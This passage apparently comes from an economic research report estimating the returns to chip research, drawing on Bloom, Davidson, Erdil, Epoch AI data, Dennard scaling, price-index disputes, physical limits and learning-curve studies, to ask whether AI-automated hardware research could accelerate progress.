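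The study estimates β by comparing research productivity at the beginning and end of a period, which differs slightly from dividing growth rates. The two methods agree for chips only because growth is assumed to have been constant. For the whole economy, research productivity fell 41-fold while effort rose 23-fold, and slower growth accounts for the difference. Dividing the growth rates for the whole economy gives an r of about 0.35, compared with 0.29 from the study's β. Erdil and colleagues advise against the study's method because it is only an approximation, but find that it gives good results in the cases where Bloom and colleagues use it. For the whole economy, they put the error in β at a few percent.

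Steady growth also matters when converting annual research to cumulative research. Suppose chip research had been growing by 20 percent a year before 1971, as it might in a young industry. By 1971, only about five years' worth of work at that year's rate would have accumulated. Cumulative effort would then have risen about 52-fold by 2014 instead of 18-fold, and r would be 3.8. But with a constant r of 3.8, growth in transistor counts would have slowed from about 75 percent a year to 26 percent over the period. The long-run record of Moore's law shows no such slowdown, so the original figure of 5 is more plausible if growth was steady.

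### What one industry's history cannot show about cause

A more serious problem with assuming constant growth is that it reduces the history of chips to two growth rates, which have a ratio whether or not one thing causes the other. Erdil and colleagues show that estimating θ, β and λ takes at least four measurements of the technology, but if growth is exactly constant, the extra measurements add no information. Setting both β and λ to zero then fits the data exactly, even though it implies that transistor counts grow 35 percent a year no matter how much research anyone does. Dividing the growth rates would still give 5.

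Everyone agrees that chips need research to improve, but long-run data are often poor at showing how much of the improvement depended on the increase in research. Erdil and colleagues regard it as a basic test of any research series that it can rule out λ = 0, the hypothesis that research input has no effect. Research input for the US economy fails this test when the outcome is TFP. Their series for chess software passes, but they still call the evidence weak because they could not correct for the influence of progress on research.

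Progress in chips probably also increases research effort, because better chips sell and the revenue pays for more research. Bloom and colleagues attribute the growth in effort to rising demand, which is consistent with this. They also note that companies often treat the next doubling as a target for their research programs. If companies hired as many people as they needed to stay on schedule, the 18-fold rise measures how much more effort the schedule required. It gives little direct evidence of how much sooner the next doubling would have come with ten times the staff.

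The fall in research productivity may also have causes other than ideas getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues mention rising regulation, cuts to basic research, and a shift toward defensive research that protects a company's market position. They also consider whether researchers spread across so many more kinds of chips that the number working on each kind hardly grew. Any of these would mean β is lower than it looks and r is higher.

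The study attributes all of the growth in transistor counts to the growth in research spending. Over the same period, chipmakers also gained production experience, better laboratory equipment and much faster computers to design with. Accounting for these other causes would lower r. If they caused half of the growth in transistor counts, r would be about 2.5. They would have to have caused about four-fifths of it for r to fall to 1.

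## Estimates from growth rates of chip price-performance and research spending

Transistor counts are only an indirect guide to how many AI researchers a budget can run. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* estimates r from price-performance itself:

$$r = \frac{\text{growth rate of FLOP per dollar}}{\text{growth rate of cumulative research spending}}$$

The two growth rates have to cover the same years and be either both annual or both continuous. An annual rate is the percentage rise from one year to the next. A continuous rate compounds at every instant, so it is lower than the annual rate for the same growth. For example, a continuous rate of 28 percent is equivalent to an annual rate of 32 percent. Davidson uses continuous rates throughout.

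### How Davidson arrives at 5.2

Davidson measures research input in dollars, using Bloom and colleagues' narrow count. He extends the count past 2015 by assuming that recent growth continued, and adjusts it for inflation.

For output, he has two sources. The long record comes from Bio Anchors, a 2020 report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra, which gave him FLOP per dollar for 1970, 2008 and 2018. For 2006 to 2022 he uses data on GPUs. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found that operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which is a continuous rate of 28 percent (ln 2 ÷ 2.46). Cumulative research spending grew at a continuous rate of 5.4 percent over the same years, so

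$$r = \frac{28}{5.4} \approx 5.2$$

Counting doublings gives the same answer. Over 16 years price-performance rose 88-fold, or 6.5 doublings, while cumulative spending rose 2.4-fold, or 1.25 doublings.

Davidson's median estimate of the current value is 5.2. The other periods he tried gave values from 4.3 to 7.1. Since he does not adjust for researchers getting in one another's way, the 5.2 corresponds to λ/β and should be compared with a threshold of 1.

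The estimate of r depends somewhat on which GPUs are included. For the models that machine learning researchers typically use, the doubling time was 2.07 years, a continuous growth rate of 33 percent, which would give an r of 6.2. For the top GPUs, *Trends in GPU price-performance* reports a doubling time of 2.95 years, or 23 percent, which would give 4.4. Price-performance charts may also understate progress for AI. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which plots Epoch's figures, counts only 32-bit calculations, but AI training now mostly uses shorter number formats that run faster.

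Davidson's 5.2 is close to the 5 that Bloom and colleagues' baseline implies for transistor counts, but the match is weak evidence for either figure because an error in the spending records they share would affect both. The match is also partly luck, because the narrow count that Davidson uses gives 7.3 for transistor counts. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2021 critique by Alexey Guzey and coauthors, who argue that the Bloom study's findings depend on how one counts research, especially for Moore's law.

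### Why faster spending takes a decade to show

The growth rate of cumulative spending is this year's spending divided by everything spent so far. It can differ a good deal from the growth rate of yearly spending. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, yearly spending on chip research once grew about 10 percent a year but only about 4 percent a year from 2000 to 2020. Cumulative spending grew 5.4 percent because its growth rate was still falling toward the new, lower rate. Dividing by the growth rate of yearly spending instead would have given an r of 7.

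The same delay applies when spending growth speeds up. Davidson guesses that yearly spending could grow 17 percent a year once governments and companies recognize how much advanced AI is worth. One of his reference points is ASML, whose research spending grew 17 percent a year from 2016 to 2021. At r = 5.2, price-performance would eventually grow 88 percent a year and double every nine months, but reaching that rate would take a long time. The table assumes that yearly and cumulative spending both grow 5 percent a year until the growth rate of yearly spending switches to 17 percent. All growth rates are continuous.

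| Years after the switch | Growth of cumulative spending | Growth of FLOP per dollar at r = 5.2 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 26% | 32 months |
| 5 | 8.4% | 44% | 19 months |
| 10 | 11.8% | 61% | 14 months |
| 20 | 15.7% | 82% | 10 months |
| Eventually | 17% | 88% | 9 months |

After ten years, the growth rate of price-performance has moved only a little over halfway from its old value to its new one. Davidson puts the lag at more than ten years.

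A one-time jump in spending, such as automation could bring, would speed up progress sooner. If yearly spending doubled overnight, cumulative spending would immediately grow 10 percent a year instead of 5, and price-performance 52 percent instead of 26. The effect would then fade unless spending kept accelerating. If yearly spending went back to growing 5 percent after the jump, growth in cumulative spending would fall to about 7 percent after ten years. Davidson worries that his main model is too conservative because it leaves out such jumps.

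### How wrong the data would have to be

For r to be as low as 1, cumulative research would have had to grow as fast as price-performance, at 28 percent a year. It would then have risen 88-fold between 2006 and 2022, and 99 percent of all chip research done by 2022 would have taken place after 2006. In Davidson's series, cumulative research rose 2.4-fold, and 58 percent of it took place after 2006.

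Price-performance growth could instead be overestimated, but for that alone to bring r down to 1, GPU price-performance would have to have improved only 2.4-fold in 16 years. Even if price-performance grew half as fast as Epoch measured and research grew twice as fast as Davidson estimated, r would still be 1.3.

Industry spending figures do contain errors, but much smaller ones. The market research firm IC Insights put the industry's research spending in 2020 at $68.4 billion, according to Evertiq's *Industry R&D spending to rise 4% after 2020 record*. A year later, Evertiq's *Semiconductor R&D spending to rise 9% after record in 2021* reported the firm's figure for 2021 as $71.4 billion, up 13 percent, which implies that spending in 2020 was only about $63 billion. A revision of $5 billion is large for one year's spending but tiny compared with the cumulative total of more than a trillion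 dollars.

Deciding what to count causes larger differences. Samsung spent 37.7 trillion won, or about $25 billion, on research in 2025, according to figures from the data firm CEO Score reported in The Korea Times' *Samsung tops global chipmakers with nearly $59.2 bil. in investment* (2026). That covers the whole company, including phones and televisions. Another data firm, TechInsights, put Samsung's chip research at $9.5 billion in 2024, as TechSpot reported. A count that wrongly included the other research would still give the right r, but only if chip research stayed a constant share of Samsung's total.

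### Counting only research on AI chips

Counting only NVIDIA's research spending can bring r much closer to 1. NVIDIA makes most of the chips used for AI, and its research spending grew 14 percent a year after inflation from 2005 to 2021, according to the *Takeoff speeds report*. If its cumulative spending grew at the same continuous rate, r would be 28 divided by 14, or 2. From 2016 to 2021 its spending grew 19 percent a year, which would give an r of 1.5.

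The ratio could be lower still for research aimed specifically at AI. Hardly anyone designed chips for neural networks in 2006, so cumulative spending on that research may well have grown 88-fold by 2022. So although the whole industry easily passes the break-even test, r for AI-specific research could be 1 or less.

But a narrow count leaves out much of the research that improved the chips. NVIDIA's GPUs became cheaper per operation partly because TSMC and ASML found ways to print smaller transistors. Suppose design and manufacturing each contributed half of the 28 percent growth in price-performance, or 14 percentage points. If design research grew 14 percent a year, design has an r of 14/14 = 1. If manufacturing research grew 5 percent a year, roughly TSMC's recent pace, manufacturing has an r of 14/5 = 2.8.

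If AI automated both kinds of research, each doubling of cumulative effort would bring one doubling from design and 2.8 from manufacturing, or 3.8 in total. If AI automated only design while manufacturing stood still, the value to compare with the threshold would be 1. The 50–50 split is only an illustration, but the right value depends on which research AI automates and need not be either NVIDIA's ratio of 2 or the industry's 5.2.

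Davidson thinks the narrow count may be more relevant over a few years, because designers can adapt chips to AI using existing manufacturing technology. Over longer periods, progress depends on new materials and new kinds of computing, so he thinks even a count of the semiconductor industry may be too narrow.

### What the division leaves out

Erdil and colleagues call dividing growth rates the "naive method" and name Davidson's report as an example. They consider it suitable for rough, order-of-magnitude estimates. Their main example of how it can mislead is Stockfish, a chess program whose developers record every test of a proposed change. The number of tests grew 23 percent a year while the program's efficiency grew 55 percent, so the naive method gives r = 2.4. When they fitted the idea production function to the full record, they found λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83, with a standard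 error of 0.15 for r. Correcting Davidson's estimate by the same proportion would lower it from 5.2 to 1.8.

Dividing growth rates gives an inaccurate estimate for chess because λ is low and growth was uneven. When λ is low, adding researchers does little to speed up progress, and much of the improvement in any period comes from people continuing their work. The division counts that improvement as a result of growth in research. Erdil and colleagues show that if research input rises without interruption, the error disappears as λ becomes large.

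For chips, the error is probably smaller. Suppose that yearly spending grew 10 percent a year until 2000 and 4 percent afterward, roughly as Davidson describes, and that the idea production function held throughout. Dividing by cumulative spending gives an r of 4.5 for 2006 to 2022, which is correct if λ is 1. If λ is 0.4, as in chess, the correct value is 3.6. The correction is only a fifth because the chip industry had already grown fairly steadily for decades by 2006.

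Accounting for the delay between research and its results could also lower the estimate. Davidson pairs the chips of 2006 to 2022 with research spending in the same years, but research on a new manufacturing process can take a decade or more to reach the market. Some of the relevant research was therefore done earlier, when cumulative spending was growing faster. In his series, cumulative spending grew 8.5 percent a year on average between 1970 and 2008, which would still give an r of 3.3 for GPUs. The equation that Erdil and colleagues fit also has no delay between research and progress, so their methods would not solve this problem.

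Reverse causation, in which sales of better chips pay for more research, is harder to deal with. Worldwide chip sales rose from $139.0 billion in 2001 to $630.5 billion in 2024, or 6.8 percent a year in current dollars, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *2025 SIA Factbook* (2025). Sales and research therefore grew at broadly similar rates, as they would if research budgets mostly followed sales.

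Economists usually handle this bias with an instrument, something that changes the amount of research but doesn't otherwise affect progress. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument for chess but found none that was both plausible and well documented. They note that the bias could go in either direction. For chips, the pandemic led companies to hold back increases in research spending in 2020 out of caution, but it also disrupted factories and changed the demand for electronics, so it could have affected price-performance directly. A better instrument would be a research subsidy that started or stopped for political reasons.

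### Better statistical methods have not reached chips

Erdil and colleagues recommend two alternatives to the division. With enough data, researchers can add random variation to the idea production function and find the values of λ and β that make the observed history most likely. With little data, they can start from a wide range of possible values and use the data to narrow it.

They applied these methods to productivity in the US economy, to chess and to four other kinds of software, but not to hardware. Nobody else appears to have published such an estimate for chips. The GPU data might support one, since they include many models released over 16 years. The estimate would also need a record of research for each of those years, but Davidson's figures after 2015 are an extrapolation.

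Steady growth would still make it hard to estimate λ and β separately. In the US economy, research and productivity rose so closely together that 67 years of data gave about as much information about the two exponents as three independent observations would. This problem affects the ratio λ/β much less, so a full analysis for chips could improve the estimate of r and give it an error range.

The closest comparison among Erdil and colleagues' software cases may be SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. They assumed that the solvers' efficiency doubled every two years, a pace similar to Moore's law. Simple division gives an r of 4.2. Their method for scarce data gives a median of 3.5, with a 90 percent range from 1.3 to 6.9. SAT solvers are the only one of the four cases whose whole range lies above 1. If the uncertainty for chips were proportionally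 the same, Davidson's 5.2 would have a lower limit of about 1.6. That is only an analogy, and the range assumes that the equation is right.

### The same division with figures up to 2025

Price-performance has recently grown faster than in Davidson's GPU data. Epoch AI added up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025 and divided the total by what buyers paid. After inflation, this ratio grew 49 percent a year (90 percent range, 36 to 66 percent), which is equivalent to a continuous rate of 40 percent (31 to 51 percent).

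Research spending has accelerated too. Intel spent $16.0 billion in 2023, which was 16 percent of the industry's total according to TechInsights' *America's Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending*. That implies a total of about $100 billion, up from $71.4 billion in 2021. In 2024, the 20 largest companies raised their spending by 17 percent in current dollars, according to TechSpot. Adjusted for 3 percent inflation, that is a continuous rate of about 13 percent a year.

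These figures are for yearly spending, but r depends on the growth of cumulative spending. If the $71.4 billion spent in 2021 was 5.4 percent of all spending up to then, the total was about $1.3 trillion. Later spending can be added by using the IC Insights forecast for 2022 and assuming that spending grew as fast in 2025 as in 2024. The total then grows about 22 percent after inflation from 2023 through 2025, a continuous rate of 6.6 percent a year. Dividing 40 by 6.6 gives an r of about 6, and the range in Epoch's trend gives values from 4.7 to 7.7.

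The same calculation for NVIDIA alone gives a much lower figure. The company's annual research spending rose from about $4 billion in 2021 to $12.5 billion in 2024. Assuming this spending had grown 14 percent a year until 2021, NVIDIA's cumulative research spending grew about 18 percent a year after inflation from 2021 to 2024, also as a continuous rate.

| Research counted | Growth rate (continuous, after inflation) | 40% divided by that rate |
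|---|---|---|
| Whole industry, cumulative | 6.6% | 6.1 |
| Whole industry, yearly spending in 2024 | 13% | 3.1 |
| NVIDIA, cumulative | 18% | 2.2 |
| NVIDIA, yearly spending in 2024 | 36% | 1.1 |

Only the rows for cumulative research are estimates of r. The other two rows show what the estimates would become if research spending kept growing at its 2024 rate for many years while price-performance improved no faster than it does now. In that case, NVIDIA's estimate would fall almost to the threshold.

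Davidson predicted in 2023 that progress in price-performance would keep slowing during the 2020s, because he expected yearly research spending to grow only about 5 percent a year. He acknowledged that a count limited to AI chips might suggest the opposite. Progress has been faster since then, but this is consistent with his r of 5.2. With cumulative spending growing 6.6 percent a year, that r predicts price-performance growth at a continuous rate of 34 percent, equivalent to 41 percent annually, which is within Epoch's range.

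However, three years is a short period for this kind of estimate, and the trend depends largely on a single change of chip generation. Price-performance hardly improved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. Using only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold rise, which is a continuous rate of 33 percent a year and implies an r of 5.1. A longer comparison supports the higher rate. Epoch found that NVIDIA's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, a continuous rate of 40 percent a year.

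Epoch's new series also differs from the old one in multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so a chip does not score higher for doing twice as many calculations on numbers half as long. This removes one source of exaggerated progress, but another remains in the prices. Google and Amazon do not pay themselves a profit margin on the chips they design, so their chips look cheaper than comparable ones from NVIDIA. If these chips make up a growing share of purchases, average price-performance rises even when no chip has improved.

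## Whether returns have held steady from 1970 to today

The estimates in the last section are based mostly on chips sold since 2006. The *Takeoff speeds report* also includes data going back to 1970, which suggest that doubling research used to bring more progress than it does now. Growth rates are continuously compounded.

| Period | Growth of cumulative research spending | Growth of FLOP per dollar | r |
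|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 |

The value for the whole period is close to the value for the early period because about 33 of the 37 doublings in price-performance came before 2008. The long-run average is therefore weak evidence about current returns. Davidson thinks the current value could be above his estimate of 5.2 if returns recover toward their long-run level, or below it if they have worsened since 2018.

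### How much of the slowdown came from lower returns

Growth in price-performance fell by 38 percentage points between the two periods, from 61 to 23 percent. Research spending was also growing more slowly, so progress would have slowed even at a constant r of 7.1:

$$7.1 \times 5.4\% \approx 38\%$$

On this calculation, slower growth in research explains 23 points of the fall (from 61 to 38 percent) and lower returns explain the other 15 (from 38 to 23 percent).

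The split depends on which change is applied first. If r drops to 4.3 while research still grows 8.5 percent a year, price-performance grows 37 percent, so lower returns account for 24 points of the slowdown and slower research for only 14. There is no good reason to prefer either order. Research growth fell by a little over a third and r by about two-fifths, so it seems fairest to call the two causes roughly equal.

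The split is based on little data, since Davidson's long record has only three values of FLOP per dollar. An error in the 2008 value would raise the estimate of r for one period and lower it for the other. If that value is twice what it should be, r was about 6.9 before 2008 and 5.5 afterward. If it is four times too high, which would be a large error, r did not fall at all. A smaller error could easily account for part of the fall.

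The delay between research and its results could have the opposite effect. Matching the chips of 2008 to 2018 with research from earlier years, when spending was growing faster, would put r below 4.3. Lower returns would then explain more of the slowdown.

### The end of Dennard scaling

Chips lost one of their main sources of improvement shortly before 2008. Manufacturing advances in steps called technology nodes. According to Flamm, each new node made a chip's smallest features 30 percent narrower, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). The cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly over the long run, partly because chipmakers occasionally moved to larger wafers. Each node therefore cut the cost of a transistor by nearly half. New nodes arrived about every three years until the mid-1990s and every two years after that.

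Smaller transistors were also faster and needed less power, a pattern known as Dennard scaling after the engineer Robert Dennard. When a transistor became 30 percent shorter, it could switch about 40 percent faster on half the power. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, so power per square millimeter stayed the same. Designers could therefore raise the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, without the chip overheating.

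A node could give 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 times as much computing from the same area of silicon, or about 1.5 doublings. Without the gain in speed, it gave one doubling. If each node took the same research effort as before, losing the extra half-doubling would lower r by about a third, from 7.1 to 4.7. This calculation is crude because it leaves out improvements in chip design and assumes that designers could use every transistor at full speed. Still, it suggests that a single physical change could account for most of the fall in r from 7.1 to 4.3.

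Dennard scaling broke down around 2003 and 2004. Running very small transistors reliably at higher speeds took disproportionately more power, and cheap cooling systems could not remove the heat. Intel and its competitors stopped relying on higher clock speeds and instead put several processors, called cores, on each chip.

Extra cores help only with work that a program can divide among them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, even an unlimited number of cores cannot make it more than ten times as fast. Heat also limits how many cores can run at full speed at once. Flamm cites a projection that by 2018 as many as half the cores on a chip might have to stay switched off.

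In his analysis of standard tests, the performance of Intel's desktop processors rose by about 60 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, by a third from 2000 to 2004, and by only 17 to 25 percent from 2005 to 2016, depending on the type of calculation.

Transistor costs kept falling for longer than transistor speeds kept rising, but cost reductions also became harder to achieve. The industry had expected to move to larger wafers around 2012 and never did. NVIDIA and AMD skipped a node and waited five years, from 2011 to 2016, to move their graphics chips to a new one. Intel introduced one node in 2014 and the next in 2019. It had forecast that the later node would cut the cost of a transistor by 21 percent a year. Flamm calculates that the two-year delay alone reduced that to less than 10 percent.

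### The dispute over processor prices

Economists disagree about how much the slowdown affected prices. The official US index shows microprocessors barely getting cheaper by the early 2010s. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, argue that the index missed most of the decline. From 2009 to 2013, the official index fell 6 percent a year, while their own index for Intel's desktop processors fell 42 percent a year.

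They trace the gap to a change in Intel's price lists. The official index follows the price of each model over time, which worked while Intel cut the price of old models as better ones appeared. Every model introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, but by the early 2010s only about a fifth did. If Intel sells a chip for $300, then introduces one that is 30 percent faster at the same price and never changes either price, buyers get more for their money, but an index that follows each model shows no change.

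The usual remedy is a hedonic index, which statistically estimates how much of a chip's price reflects its quality and then tracks the price of a given level of quality. The dispute is mainly about how to measure quality. Byrne and colleagues use scores on performance tests. When they used technical features such as clock speed instead, the decline in their index slowed sharply after 2004, much like the decline in the official one. They think those features don't capture the improvements Intel made after clock speeds stopped rising.

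Flamm does use technical features, and his index also slows sharply. He argues that features such as the number of cores and the amount of memory affect a chip's production cost as well as its speed, so an index that leaves them out can be badly wrong. In a simulated market where quality-adjusted prices fell by $10, controlling only for speed gave an estimated fall of $75.

The value of r depends heavily on the choice of index. The last column of the table shows each price decline as a continuous growth rate divided by 5.4 percent, the growth rate of cumulative research.

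| Price index | Years | Price decline per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official US index | 2009–2013 | 6% | 1.1 |
| Flamm | 2009 to mid-2014 | 7% | 1.3 |
| Byrne and colleagues | 2009–2013 | 42% | 10 |

Neither extreme is a believable estimate of the returns to research, because list prices over a few years depend heavily on competition, and Intel faced little in desktop processors after 2006. Flamm's own index gives an r of about 3.4 over the longer period from 2004 to 2014.

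A simpler check uses neither statistical model. Byrne and colleagues found that the performance of newly introduced chips rose 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013, while their average list price fell 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013. Together these imply that performance per dollar rose about 45 percent a year, or 37 percent as a continuous rate, which gives an r of 6.9. With Flamm's lower figures for performance, r is between 5.1 and 6.3. These figures are averages across chip models and ignore how many of each Intel sold, but they suggest that returns fell less than Davidson's 4.3 implies.

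Nobody disputes that performance growth itself has slowed. Byrne and colleagues estimate that performance grew 60 percent a year in the 1990s, 41 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, and 29 percent a year after that. Flamm also finds a slowdown in memory chips, where the estimates do not depend on Intel's price lists. South Korean export prices for computer memory fell 38 percent a year from 2005 to 2011, then rose 2 percent a year until 2016. By then, three companies made most of the world's memory, so weaker competition may again be part of the reason.

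### AI chips and gains that may not repeat

The end of Dennard scaling affected AI chips less than desktop processors. Neural networks mostly multiply large grids of numbers, which thousands of small cores can do in parallel. Designers also added tensor cores, which multiply and add whole blocks of numbers at once, and switched to shorter number formats.

A 2019 study by Asya Bergal, which Epoch AI summarizes, roughly indicates how much these changes could add. Again, r comes from dividing by research growth of 5.4 percent.

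| Type of calculation | Doubling time of performance per dollar | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 4.4 years | 2.9 |
| 16-bit | 3.0 years | 4.3 |
| 16-bit, multiplying and adding in one step | 1.8 years | 7.1 |

By these figures, more than half of the fastest growth rate came from changing the type of calculation. Epoch has little confidence in the earlier studies, which used smaller datasets, and its estimate of the doubling time for GPUs is much shorter than Bergal's for 32-bit calculations. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* also reports rapid progress within a single format. The performance of AI chips on 16-bit numbers rose 36 percent a year, and new formats and tensor cores added further gains. But chips have also become more expensive, so performance per dollar has grown more slowly than performance per chip.

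Shorter number formats cannot keep adding to progress for long. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. Specialization has a similar limit. If a tenth of a chip's circuitry does useful arithmetic, a better layout can raise the chip's output at most tenfold. Such gains make r look higher while they last, but automated researchers could not count on repeating them.

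Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts growth in performance per dollar at 49 percent a year after correcting for the length of the numbers used, so shorter numbers do not fully explain the rapid progress since 2023. By the last section's calculation, this growth rate gives an r of about 6, which would mean that returns have regained much of what they lost after 2008.

Part of the apparent recovery may come from a change of product, because Davidson's early figures cover computing in general, while Epoch's cover only AI chips. The switch to a new generation of chips also made progress very uneven. According to Epoch AI, chips bought in 2024 offered 23 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 offered 91 percent more than those bought in 2024. If r were calculated separately for each year, it would jump from about 3 to about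 10, even though the difficulty of research did not change that quickly.

The longer comparison, in which NVIDIA's chips became 37 times as cost-effective between 2016 and 2025, smooths out these jumps but includes the one-time gain from adding tensor cores. It starts with the P100, NVIDIA's last major data-center chip without them.

### How much room is left before physical limits

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, estimate the physical limit on the energy efficiency of CMOS, the present technology, which builds chips from silicon transistors that work as switches. Their model adds up the energy an operation uses to switch transistors and to send signals along the wires between them. They give each quantity in the model a range of values, such as 30 to 3,000 transistor switches per operation, and draw from these ranges many times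 to see which limits are likely.

They find a 50 percent chance that progress will stop before chips are 200 times as energy-efficient as NVIDIA's H100, with a range from 50 to 1,000 times. A 200-fold gain is 7.6 doublings. The H100 dates from 2022, so newer chips have already achieved part of this gain.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the 200-fold figure for current technology and then asks how far a different technology could go. Landauer's principle says that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, which allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule of energy. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in two numbers and puts out one, so it erases at least eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps:

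$$\frac{3\times10^{20}\ \text{erasures per joule}}{10\ \text{erasures per operation}} = 3\times10^{19}\ \text{operations per joule}$$

Current chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement, or about 21 doublings. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go further.

These limits concern energy, whereas r is about cost. Ho and colleagues note that energy is only a small part of the cost of computing, so chips could become cheaper without becoming more efficient. But if electricity were a tenth of the total cost, even free chips would make computing only ten times cheaper, so over many doublings energy efficiency has to improve too.

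In the *Takeoff speeds report*, r declines toward zero as hardware nears its limits, so how soon r falls below 1 depends on how far away those limits are. Under the straight-line rule that Davidson and Houlden use for software, a field that starts with an r of 5.2 and has 7.6 doublings left keeps r above 1 for about six of them, improving 70-fold. Using the range that Ho and colleagues give for the distance to the limits, the improvement is between 24-fold and 265-fold. If the Landauer limit is the true ceiling, the improvement is more than 100,000-fold.

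The date of automation matters for the same reason. If energy efficiency doubled every 1.7 years, as price-performance has done recently, human researchers would use up a 200-fold improvement in about 13 years. AI that took over chip research near the end of that period would start with a much lower r, unless the industry had found a new technology by then.

Some experts have thought for years that the current technology is nearly exhausted. Flamm quotes Bill Holt, then Intel's head of manufacturing, as saying in 2016 that Intel would need a new chip technology within four or five years and did not yet know which. In 2018 GlobalFoundries gave up developing smaller transistors, leaving only Intel, Samsung and TSMC at the leading edge. Flamm expected computing costs to fall much more slowly and thought software might become the main source of progress. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*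 argues that transistors will probably stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometers, a few atoms across.

These experts were right that shrinking was becoming harder, but price-performance has held up better than they expected. AI chips made most of their 37-fold gain after Holt's warning. When shrinking flash memory cells further was no longer worthwhile, manufacturers stacked them in layers instead.

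Davidson did not investigate the engineering limits in detail, but he argues that his model already allows for them because each doubling takes more research than the last and r itself declines. A new technology might also progress faster than the present one. Forethought expects r to fall as the limits approach but thinks it will probably stay above 1 at first. It gives a 65 percent chance that the chip technology loop could accelerate without help from software.

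### How many more such declines would bring r to 1

The value of r fell from 7.1 to 4.3, a drop of 2.8, or 39 percent. How many more drops it would take to reach 1 depends on whether r loses the same amount or the same percentage each time.

| Current value of r | Falls of 2.8 needed | Falls of 39% needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 (2008–2018) | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 5.2 (GPUs, 2006–2022) | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 6 (AI chips, 2023–2025) | 1.8 | 3.6 |

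r fell slowly relative to hardware progress. Price-performance doubled about 18 times between 1989 and 2013, the midpoints of Davidson's two periods. If r kept falling at that pace from 5.2, it would reach 1 after about 28 more doublings if it fell by the same amount with each doubling, or about 60 if it fell by the same percentage. Forethought's calculation leaves only about 21 doublings before the Landauer limit, so physical limits would bring r below 1 before the historical trend did.

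Most of the past fall in r may have come from a single loss, the end of Dennard scaling, rather than from a steady decline, and r could have stayed level afterward. The next comparable loss would be the end of transistor shrinking. If shrinking accounts for half of recent progress, losing it would cut r from 5.2 to 2.6. For r to fall to 1, shrinking would have to account for about four-fifths of that progress.

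## Statistical evidence on research versus production experience

The estimates so far attribute all progress in chips to research. But over the same decades companies also made more and more chips, and manufacturers of almost any product learn to make it more cheaply with practice. If practice caused much of the progress, AI that took over chip research would speed up only the rest, and r would be lower than the growth rates suggest.

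### Wright's law and the learning rate

Theodore Wright, who later headed American aircraft production in the Second World War, proposed in 1936 that the cost of making an airplane falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubles. Economists call this Wright's law, or the learning curve:

$$c = c_0 Z^{-b}, \qquad \text{learning rate} = 1 - 2^{-b}$$

Here c is the cost of one unit, c₀ is a constant, and Z is cumulative output, the total number of units produced to date. The exponent b is the output elasticity, so 1 percent more cumulative output lowers the cost by about b percent. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. When b = 0.32, the learning rate is 20 percent, so a chip that costs $100 after one million units costs $80 after two million and $64 after four million.

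Since price-performance rises as cost falls, b is the number of times price-performance doubles when cumulative output doubles. It is the production counterpart of r, which measures returns to research.

In chip factories, learning mostly raises the yield, the share of chips that work. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that up to 90 percent of a new chip's output can be defective at first, but less than 10 percent later. Raising the yield from 10 to 90 percent gives nine times as many working chips from the same silicon wafers.

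### Learning rates measured in chip production

For years the standard learning rate for chips was 28 percent. Irwin and Klenow traced it to a US Commerce Department calculation based on an investment bank's newsletter, which compared average prices with total output from 1964 to 1975 and controlled for nothing else.

Their own data cover 32 firms and seven generations of DRAM, the standard computer memory chip, quarterly from 1974 to 1992. They had prices and shipments but no costs. A new chip's price falls partly because rivals enter the market and squeeze profit margins, so they inferred each firm's costs using its market share and a model of competition. The learning rate averaged 20 percent. A firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one.

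When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall with time as well as with experience, the average rate fell only to 18 percent, but the rates for individual generations were less stable. The rate for one-megabit chips dropped from 18 percent to 1 percent, while the rate for four-megabit chips rose from 19 percent to 32 percent. Irwin and Klenow also had no data on research that firms did after a generation entered production. If such research lowered costs, their method would attribute the savings to experience.

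A newer study, by Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, covers the processors and other logic chips that foundries made for outside designers from 2004 to 2019. The learning rate depends heavily on whose experience counts:

| Foundries learn from | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| Their own output of the same type of chip | 4.5% |
| Their own output of all types | 12.4% |
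| Their own output of all types, plus foreign output of the same type | 22.3% |

This is because Chinese foundries, which began making one type of chip after foundries in Taiwan and Japan, charged less from the beginning and then cut prices slowly. The slow cuts suggest slow learning if foundries learn only from their own output, but if they also learn from others, the low starting price suggests that China benefited from Taiwanese and Japanese experience. A subsidy for early production could produce the same pattern. Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule this out, though they find the pattern in other latecomer countries too.

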